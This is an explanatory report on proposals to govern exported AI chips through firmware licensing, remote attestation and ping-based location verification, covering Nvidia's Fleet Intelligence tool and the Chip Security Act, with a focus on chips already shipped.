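# CNAS proposals for governable AI chips and location verification, and the problem of chips already shipped

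## "Secure, Governable Chips": the 2024 design and what it assumes about the hardware

Governable AI chips are processors with built-in ways to check, and in some designs enforce, rules about their use. "AI chip" here means a processor that data centers use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100; the industry also calls these processors GPUs. Several of the main proposals come from authors at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that takes no institutional positions, so each publication carries only its authors' views. These authors want to help the US government enforce its limits on chip exports by making chips depend on a renewable license and by checking where exported chips are. Both ideas face the problem that a great many AI chips have already left the factory without the necessary features.

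The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, out of concern that capable AI systems could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance. A year later it tightened the rules and required licenses for dozens more countries it suspected of passing chips on. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri give this history in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper published that December. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, formalized permission to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Exporters still need a license, but the review is more flexible, and the law firm Mayer Brown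 (2026) described US policy as "in flux".

Chipmakers mostly lose track of their chips after selling them. Exporters screen buyers against the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of organizations, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. The CNAS working paper recounts a case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Because officials can't tell who holds a chip or how it is being used, they apply export controls to whole categories of products, which burdens harmless buyers and gives foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers.

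CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting the missing control into the hardware. CNAS published the report in January 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where the first author, Onni Aarne, was a consultant on compute governance (CNAS, 2024). Aarne's co-authors at CNAS were Fist, an engineer who had worked at an AI hardware company, and Caleb Withers, an AI policy researcher. They used the term "on-chip governance" for secure physical mechanisms in a chip or its associated hardware that can verify or enforce rules. Later CNAS papers say "hardware-enabled mechanisms". They suggested that, with such a mechanism, a change in export rules could reach the chip as a software update.

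### From start-up to shut-off

The design begins with firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, because whoever controls the firmware controls what the chip reports and what it will run. The maker can update firmware after the chip is sold. The core of the design is a hardened security module, a dedicated processor on the chip that checks at startup that the firmware is genuine and up to date.

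A chip checks that firmware is genuine by its digital signature. The maker signs each release with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. This check alone doesn't block old firmware, since last year's release has a valid signature too. Chips therefore also use rollback protection, in which a counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip will accept. Petrie (2024) calls this counter a ratchet in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a technical proposal that builds on the CNAS report.

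Remote attestation lets an outsider check the chip too. The chip collects facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with a private key that no other chip has. The maker keeps a record of every chip's public key, so a regulator can confirm which chip signed the report and what firmware it runs. "Secure, Governable Chips" pairs this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of the processor that protects code and data while the chip works on them. Since the owner can't alter what happens inside, an outsider can trust a result without seeing the code or data used to produce it. A developer could use this to prove how much computation a training run had consumed. A White House order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report that figure above a set threshold. All of this depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because an owner who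 copied it to a second chip could pass that chip off as the original.

An operating license is a digital key that expires. The module checks for a current license that the maker or a regulator has issued for that particular chip. "Secure, Governable Chips" compares these licenses to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Petrie worked out a minimal version in detail. Each license is a small signed file with a device ID, a license serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the device ID is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, then counts down the allowance as it computes. At zero, it halts and checks for the next license. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

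The CNAS module blocks the chip if its firmware is out of date or its license has expired. Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older firmware version, but it can't force an update, because a chip cut off from the network can't detect that a newer version exists. An expiring license can force one if the issuer makes renewal depend on the update. The December CNAS paper accordingly lists forced updating among the uses of licenses, and "Secure, Governable Chips" says that after the discovery of a security hole users would have "no choice but to update".

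Attestation is for verification, while licensing is for enforcement. Attestation lets an owner make a claim about a chip that someone else can test. The owner can decline, and the chip keeps running whatever the result. "Secure, Governable Chips" proposes using the license to stop a chip when, for example, its owner acquired it in breach of an export agreement or refuses a verification that the law requires. This works even if nobody can find the chip, because it stops when the next license doesn't arrive and needs no shut-off signal. Location checks, such as timing a signal between the chip and a server at a known place, are a form of verification, and the December paper suggests basing licensing decisions on them.

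### What existing chips could already do

According to "Secure, Governable Chips", AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features. The iPhone uses them to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centers haven't been compromised. Among AI chips, Nvidia's latest data center models have firmware verification and rollback protection, and the H100 and its successors have trusted execution environments, according to the December CNAS paper. Much of the hardware for metering a chip's work also existed already.

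Rollback protection is already in use. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use Secure AI features on Hopper, the H100's generation, that after installing firmware 1.8.0 or later they have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Licensing also has a commercial precedent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip.

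A chip with features that could support licensing is still some way from one that won't run without a license. In late 2024 there was still "no widely deployed technical solution", in the working paper's words, for stopping an unauthorized user after export. "Secure, Governable Chips" judged that moderate development effort could probably close the functional gaps. One possible gap is in secure memory for recording used licenses. Petrie couldn't establish how much an H100 has left, and guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license used one bit, 100 bits would allow 100 six-day licenses, enough for about 20 months. Petrie's remedy is to make each license cover more use, but a regulator would then have to wait longer for a cut-off to take effect.

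The harder gap was physical security. The H100's protections don't hold against someone who can physically tamper with the chip, and for export controls the potential attacker is the customer, who has the chip in hand.

### When the owner is the attacker

Commercial chip security generally protects the owner's data and designs from outsiders. With on-chip governance, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the users themselves may be the attackers. How hard they will try varies greatly, and "Secure, Governable Chips" distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care whether they are detected.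 A cloud company that depends on American suppliers would normally fall near the minimally adversarial end of this range, and a state-backed laboratory working with smuggled chips would fall at the openly adversarial end.

The settings need different hardware. A tamper-evident chip keeps an indelible mark of any attempt to interfere with it, which deters people who fear discovery, but only if an inspector occasionally checks. A tamper-proof chip has to defeat the attempt itself, so it depends less on inspections and is the only kind that suits an openly adversarial setting. Real devices fall in between, and the December CNAS paper argues that an imperfect enclosure can still deter attackers if opening it costs enough or risks destroying the chip. Petrie accepts that a license stored only in firmware would be open to physical attack, but doubts that a smuggler could reliably repeat a delicate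 hardware modification across thousands of chips. A software flaw is more worrying at that scale, because a buggy firmware release would stay exploitable indefinitely on every chip that had never been updated past it.

*Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of dedicated technical work. *can hardware save us from software*, a forecasting essay on the forum LessWrong that draws on the report's table of threats and development times, gives a range from months for basic firmware measures to between four and eight years for fully tamper-proof chips. The difference may lie in how much protection counts as adequate, and for chips going to China the longer figure seems safer to plan on. Both estimates count from when chip makers begin the work. According to the essay, written around the start of 2026, chip companies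 had not been leading the work on tamper-evidence or tamper-proofing. A separate project to build a secure enclosure with its own rule-checking processor had received about $4 million and demonstrated a prototype in November 2024, then stalled.

### The back-door objection

A chip that depends on a regulator's approval raises the worry that the regulator will use it to spy, or to switch off machines at will. The Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device, set a precedent with a built-in back door that let officials get at private data. "Secure, Governable Chips" argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The user would make a claim and the hardware would let another party confirm it, while the code and data stay confidential. The mechanisms would be confined mainly to data center chips, leaving out consumer products unless export controls covered those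 too. The December paper recommends following the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, and avoiding that of Clipper. It adds that a license does not imply remote shutdown at will, which it does not advocate, and that issuing a license could require the agreement of several parties, companies as well as governments.

This addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about control. A regulator can still shut down a chip by declining to renew its license, though the chip will work until its current allowance runs out. Fist and colleagues clearly see this as a benefit. Knight (2024), reporting on the proposal in *Wired*, described cutting off access to AI training by refusing a new license, and quoted Fist on rules that would let a company deploy a model only if it had scored above a threshold on, for example, a safety evaluation. So an owner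 who is satisfied that the chip leaks nothing still has to trust whoever signs the licenses. Requiring several signatures spreads that trust among the signers and guards against someone forging licenses with a single stolen key.

### Getting it built, and the chips already abroad

Chip companies would have to do most of the engineering, and the recommendations are largely about giving them a reason to do it. "Secure, Governable Chips" recommends that the White House issue an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. The Commerce Department would promise firms better access to foreign markets in return for specified security features, and would license exports to different countries according to the features on the device. NIST would coordinate research that can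 be done outside the chip companies, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures. Government-run testing programs would pay people to find flaws, and diplomats would bring in the countries that matter most to the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The paper also calls on chip firms to start without waiting for a mandate. The scheme would still need a way to track who owns data center chips, plus physical inspections where tampering is a concern.

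"Secure, Governable Chips" proposes introducing the mechanisms in stages rather than waiting for the finished product. In the short term, firmware updates "could be deployed to exported AI chips", carrying an early operating license tied to the terms of the export license. Although "exported" could suggest chips already overseas, the paper presents the updates as an extra precaution for "already-planned AI chip exports" to places with a high risk of diversion. Those chips have not shipped yet, so the seller can load the new firmware before delivery, and the government can make that a condition of the export license. The later stages, tamper-evident devices and then stronger security in subsequent generations, apply to new hardware.

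That wording doesn't rule out sending the update to chips sold earlier, and in theory many of them could run it. Petrie thought firmware licensing might reach both new and previously sold chips within a year, since the H100 appears to have the security features it needs. But it would be hard to get anyone to install the update.

An H100 sold in 2023, with the protections that Nvidia documents, rejects firmware that Nvidia didn't sign and versions older than its recorded minimum. The firmware it shipped with passes both tests and will keep passing them, because nothing on the chip expires. If Nvidia released licensing firmware tomorrow, the owner could decline it and keep using the chip. The CNAS security module would block a chip that hadn't been updated, but this chip doesn't have the module, and a firmware substitute could arrive only through the update the owner declined. The design can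 therefore compel updates only on chips that already have the module or a firmware substitute for it. *can hardware save us from software* calls the firmware route for old chips straightforward, a matter of mandating the update, but that is true only for owners whom a mandate can reach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure variant that would spread thousands of authorization checks across the silicon, but it is designed for upcoming generations of chips.

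Petrie treats new chips and chips already sold separately. New ones would get the licensing firmware at the factory, with the ratchet already set so that no older version will load. For chips already sold, Petrie would have governments compel the update by law if they can. Failing that, BIS could reserve its presumption of approval (approving a buyer's future purchases by default) for owners who update, and chip makers could make the update a condition of the warranty. An owner who installs the update can't easily go back, since the ratchet blocks the old firmware and attestation can prove that it does. These are reasonable ways to pressure a company that expects to keep buying American chips under its own name, but the buyer of a smuggled H100 has no warranty to lose and files no applications with BIS.

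## Location verification in CNAS's later papers: how it works and what it can prove

The later CNAS papers start with location verification, which is easier to implement than an operating license. In a December 2024 working paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri advised US policymakers to look for mechanisms that were "implementable immediately", and gave country-level location verification as an example. This means checking which country a chip is in, or at least which country it isn't in. Mechanisms with higher stakes would need more research first, because a rushed version might force a poor trade-off between security and usability.

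Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would use export licensing to encourage secure location verification. Exporters to places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates already needed a license, with a presumption of approval. That presumption would remain for chips with secure location verification but become a presumption of denial for chips without it.

Six months later, Grunewald and Fist (2025) proposed a fuller plan in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They recommended that chip designers write the feature, send it to export-controlled chips as a firmware update, and set up servers outside China to run the checks. As a condition of import, BIS could then require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips aren't in China, but the plan includes no way to switch chips off. Nvidia could begin alone, since it had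 an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market and all the evidence of AI chip smuggling so far concerned its products.

### How many chips went missing

Grunewald and Fist wanted location checks partly because nobody knew how many chips were being smuggled. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. By their estimate, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

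The estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of totals. Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. On the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising controlled Nvidia chips online, so Grunewald and Fist used a 90 percent range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. On the second route, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts and order directly from server builders or chip makers. Grunewald and Fist allowed for one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent chance to the first route operating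 alone and 20 percent to both operating together, and left about 5 percent for the possibility that the framework was wrong.

Most of the result comes from the first route. Seventy-five vendors selling 130 chips a month, roughly the geometric mean of each range, would sell about 117,000 chips a year, which is already close to the published median. But the top of the range for monthly sales is almost 60 times the bottom, and both figures come from press reports about an illegal trade. The authors also concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understated its difficulties.

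They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although some of the listings were probably fake. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the combined total for 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000 chips, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. These estimates are good enough to show that the trade matters, but an investigator can't use them to find a particular chip.

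### Timing a signal

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a May 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), provides the technical groundwork for the location check. It compares several ways of locating a chip and favors timing a signal sent to the chip and back. GPS is far more precise, but it is easy to fake and its satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center. Methods that infer a location from internet addresses or nearby networks are also easy to fool. Timing a signal gives a much rougher location, but because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

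A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location, starts the check by sending the chip a short message, or ping, containing an unpredictable number. The chip signs the message with its private key, as it does in remote attestation, and sends it back. The server verifies the signature, which shows that this chip answered this message, and measures how long the exchange took. It uses its own clock, so the measurement doesn't depend on the chip's.

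The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance. (IAPS writes the formula with the one-way time, which gives 200 km per millisecond and the same limit.)

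The result is a circle around the server, with the chip somewhere inside it. Pinpointing the chip would take several servers with overlapping circles, and even then the error might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 km. Export enforcement doesn't always need a precise location, because if one circle stops short of the Chinese border, the chip isn't in China.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip sold to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 km from the server. That rules out China, whose nearest part, leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, is Hainan, roughly 1,900 to 2,000 km from Singapore. If the chip replies in 30 milliseconds, it could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hainan and Hong Kong. The chip may have moved there, or it may still be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network,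 and the reply time alone can't show which.

With this landmark, a chip passes the check only if its reply arrives within about 19 milliseconds. A cautious regulator might set a stricter limit, because some transmission routes are faster than ordinary fiber. No route could beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second.

| Round-trip time | Farthest possible distance, fiber speed | Farthest possible distance, light in a vacuum | Is Hainan ruled out? |
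|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fiber speed |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The stricter limit can make honest owners fail the check. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected that chips close to a landmark would often reply too slowly to meet the limit, perhaps in more than half of cases.

Real networks are much slower than the ideal cable the formula assumes. IAPS describes a packet of data sent from Moscow to New York that passed through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km to reach a place about 7,500 km away. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A reply that slow can't narrow down a chip's location, because it allows for a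 distance of up to 35,600 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

The remedy is to put landmarks close to the honest owners. IAPS thought that several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need many more, each covering one large city or subregion. Seoul is about 350 km from the nearest part of China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 3 milliseconds. Gdansk in Poland is less than 100 km from the Kaliningrad region of Russia, which is also a restricted destination, so the limit there would be under 1 millisecond.

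### Chips that don't answer

The method lets a willing owner prove compliance. Grunewald and Fist present this as a privacy advantage, since the owner proves roughly where the chips are "if and when the user chooses to do so", and the chip designer gets no other data. Because the check depends on the owner's cooperation, it can't find a smuggled chip. If the owner blocks the server's messages or never installs the software, there is no reply to time.

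A chip's failure to respond to a location check is still useful information if a response was expected. Grunewald and Fist suggest that chip designers ask buyers to verify their chips within a month of shipment, keep a list of who bought which chips, and investigate whenever a notable batch goes missing. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could have passed a location check while they were in the local data center. But a check repeated after they left for China would have failed or gone unanswered, and BIS would have known which chips to ask about and who had bought them.

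Fist made a similar point in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He said BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" and that location checks would at least identify the chips that are very likely not smuggled. That would help BIS, which had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote.

Location verification can help investigators find smuggled chips only if most lawful owners take part. If 95 of every 100 chips in a country respond to location checks, investigators can look into the other five, but if only five respond, they have 95 to look into. Chips sold before the feature existed lack the software to respond, so the checks can't distinguish a lawfully owned H100 from a smuggled one. An update could add the software, but owners might not install it.

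A chip that passes the location check may still be doing work that the export rules are meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass in either case. This is a fair objection to treating location as proof of good conduct, but it does little to weaken the case for using location to detect physical smuggling. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but CNAS asked only for periodic proof that a chip was outside China.

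Someone could also cheat the check, which identifies a chip by its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that a person with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that anyone smuggling chips for a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of them. IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it.

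The December CNAS paper also sketches a version that would restore enforcement. The chip would start the exchange, measure the time itself, and slow down automatically if it couldn't show that it was outside a restricted region, including when it had no contact with the server. But a smuggler would physically possess the measuring device, so this version needs much stronger protection against tampering than one in which the server measures the time.

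### What it costs, compared with inspections

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The December CNAS paper repeats the figure and adds that Nvidia's attestation software for the H100, then in early access, might already contain the core functionality. For comparison, BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and the Malaysian order alone was worth $120 million. The system would still be cheap if it cost several times the estimate. However, IAPS assumed that manufacturers would add the software before the final sale, so its figure is a poor guide to the cost of adding it to chips that customers already have.

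The alternative is to send people to look. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the options in a 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

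The paper judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The paper recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

To choose between the two methods that qualified, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is a strong result on relative cost, and it fits the IAPS estimate. It doesn't show that pings would catch most smuggled chips, since a cheap method can detect more chips per dollar and still miss many of them.

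Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based checks have "serious limitations." He expected location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought it was impossible to know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. He believed that no enforcement system could prevent smuggling completely and that the realistic aim was to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

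CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system to narrow the search, with a small number of physical inspections to follow up. In a case like the Malaysian one, inspectors looking for a batch that had stopped responding would go to the address where the chips last responded and find them gone. BIS would then have evidence against the buyer and the broker, and a reason to refuse their next order, but the 2,400 chips would still be working in China.

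## Adding location checks to shipped chips by software update: Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which is free monitoring software, can add a form of location check to chips already in customers' data centers. It was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025 and when the company released it generally in May 2026. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. This is so far the main practical test of adding location checks after sale.

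According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which would use the chips' confidential computing features. Those features also support remote attestation. That month Nvidia publicly described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring power use, temperature and errors across a fleet of chips. The company said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

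### What customers install

Fleet Intelligence is server software, not firmware. The customer installs a small Linux program, called an agent, on the server that houses the chips and enrolls the server with a token from Nvidia's website. The agent then streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia said at the May release that the agent is read-only, so it can't change how a server is configured. The customer can remove it with a one-line command given on Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, or run it in an offline mode that writes its data to local files.

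This makes the tool much easier to add to an old chip than licensing firmware would be. An owner doesn't have to accept an irreversible update or worry that a missed renewal will stop the chip. For the same reason, an owner who removes the agent still has a working chip.

The tool can also check a chip's identity through remote attestation. Nvidia's attestation service compares the chip's signed report with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Chips from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, such as the H100, can run the agent without attestation, so their owners get monitoring but no signed proof of which chip sent the readings. The supported-chip list Nvidia publishes with the agent omits the A100, which is from the generation before Hopper.

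The installation page for Nvidia's tool limits its attestation to Blackwell and later chips, on systems that aren't running in confidential computing mode. This is a setback for the plan to cover chips that shipped before anyone required location-check features. In December 2024, the CNAS working paper had suggested that Nvidia's attestation software for the H100, a Hopper chip, might already contain the core of a location check. The H100 does support attestation as part of confidential computing, so the hardware may not be the obstacle, and Nvidia might be able to extend the tool's attestation to Hopper with more software.

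Nvidia's documentation is vaguer about location. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how customers can group machines into "compute zones" by data center, state or country. A new machine appears as "unassigned" until the customer picks a zone, so the zone doesn't prove where the machine is, and the guide describes no method of checking it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server telemetry and communications latency, which sounds like a version of the timing check that CNAS authors favored. A timed and signed reply from a Blackwell chip could put an upper limit on how far away that particular chip is, but on an H100 without attestation, the same timing would show only that some computer running the software was within range.

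### What Nvidia has made compulsory

The November announcement presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool covers "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field". The company will continue to check chips in person at customer sites.

Nvidia didn't say how many of its chips are in use, so the share that the 100,000 represent is unknown, but it seems small. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000. Nvidia also didn't say how many of the covered chips are Hoppers, which can't attest through the tool.

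Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other details Nvidia didn't give: when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, what happens to a company that declines, and whether BIS will see the data outside audits. Nvidia also didn't say whether a neocloud must install the tool on chips it already owns, which is the most important detail for legacy stock. Voltgrid News interprets the requirement as a condition of buying. Even if that is right, Nvidia could require customers to enroll their old chips before receiving new ones.

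That would be a strong incentive for companies that expect to keep buying. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. The same month, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new rules would slow business with honest customers, but said that if promising to use the tool would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

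### Which chips a retrofit can reach

A location check added after sale works only if four conditions hold:

- The chip has a secret identity key that the checking software can use.
- The chip maker issues the software for that generation of chip.
- The owner installs it and keeps it running.
- The chip can exchange messages with a landmark server that is close enough for the timing to mean something.

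Known owners who are willing to cooperate can meet all four conditions with a recent chip, but they may need help with the last if the nearest landmark is too far away or the data center keeps its machines off the internet.

Unwilling known owners have chips that can run the software but choose not to install it. Because their addresses are known, Nvidia can refuse to sell them more chips, and BIS can deny their next license or send an inspector. The November requirement should make the most difference for this group.

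The holder of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive not to install the software. Refusing future sales is a weak threat against a buyer who uses shell companies, because the buyer can place the next order through a new one.

Some chips are too old for strong attestation, even if their owners cooperate. Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprinting, which recognizes a chip by its physical characteristics, might eventually substitute for the key used in attestation. But it requires an earlier measurement of the chip, taken when its identity was certain, so the owner of a chip already in the field would have to cooperate at least once. In the meantime, an inspector can read the serial numbers.

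A simplified example shows how much the check would leave unresolved. Suppose a maker has exported one million chips, divided as in the table. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Group | Chips | Signed reply? | What investigators could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent chips, cooperative known owners | 600,000 | Yes | Spot checks only |
| Recent chips, unwilling known owners | 150,000 | No | Withhold sales or licenses, or inspect |
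| Older chips, known owners | 150,000 | No | Inspect serial numbers |
| Smuggled chips of any age | 100,000 | No | Question the first buyer |

The check accounts for 600,000 chips and leaves 400,000 unverified. Smuggled chips make up 10 percent of exported chips but 25 percent of the unverified ones, so the check makes the search easier. If the maker then persuaded all the unwilling owners to enroll, 250,000 chips would still be unverified, and 40 percent of those would be smuggled. Inspectors could also visit the owners of the older chips. If they found all 150,000, only the smuggled chips would remain unverified, and investigators would know who first bought each one but not where it had gone.

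If only 100,000 of the million chips replied, roughly the number that Fleet Intelligence covers now, one in nine of the 900,000 that didn't reply would be smuggled. Checking those chips would find smuggled ones hardly more often than checking exported chips at random.

The calculation also assumes that the maker knows exactly which chips went abroad and who should have them. Suppose it sold another million chips in the United States, where owners don't have to enroll, and its records don't distinguish the two markets. With 600,000 replies, 1.4 million chips would not have replied, and only about 7 percent of those would be smuggled. Scrapped chips and spares in storage would add to that number. Unrecorded resales would send investigators to a company that had lawfully sold its chips years earlier.

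Licensing firmware of the kind Petrie proposed could enforce an agreement with a known owner even after the owner changed its mind, but the firmware would also have to be installed on the chip first.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress could make location checks compulsory for all exporters through the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

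Rehman (2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical post on LessWrong. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

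The duty therefore applies only when a chip moves or changes hands. It would cover a company in Malaysia that imports a chip after the deadline or buys a used one from another company there, but probably not one that bought its chips in 2023 and leaves them where they are. The wording is slightly ambiguous, since "is exported" could at a stretch describe any chip now abroad. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), was clearer because it required the mechanism "before" export or transfer. But the March text has a clause on stronger mechanisms that Commerce might require later, which applies "at the time" of export or transfer. This suggests that the drafters had future shipments in mind.

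Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later version of the bill in June as an addition to the House's annual defense authorization act. The main duty still covers a chip that "is exported", while a separate enforcement power lets Commerce verify the owner and location of a chip that "has been exported". Commerce could therefore look for legacy chips and record where each one is and who uses it, but that power does not require the owner of a stationary chip to install anything. The amendment also lets Commerce demand information for the record from people involved in making, selling or guarding chips, though this applies to chips "being exported" or transferred.

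The bill also would not guarantee location software on new exports. Under the June definition, a security mechanism can be a periodic on-site audit, a periodic statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a ping-based check through a landmark server. Commerce would choose among these and could set different rules for different regions and companies. Audits work on chips of any age, but Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could have time to move incriminating equipment. The smuggler who set up 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to satisfy inspectors shows that the concern is realistic.

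The June version is weaker than the March one on the point that matters most for interpreting a chip's failure to respond to a location check. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, while under the June version the rule "may include" one. The June version also limits the main duty to what Commerce recommends after studying feasibility and cost, and allows a waiver if the requirement would unduly burden American competitiveness.

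Huizenga's amendment also avoids the operating licenses described in "Secure, Governable Chips". It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This favors software like Fleet Intelligence, which could in principle run on many chips sold before the law.

The timetable is slow. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them.

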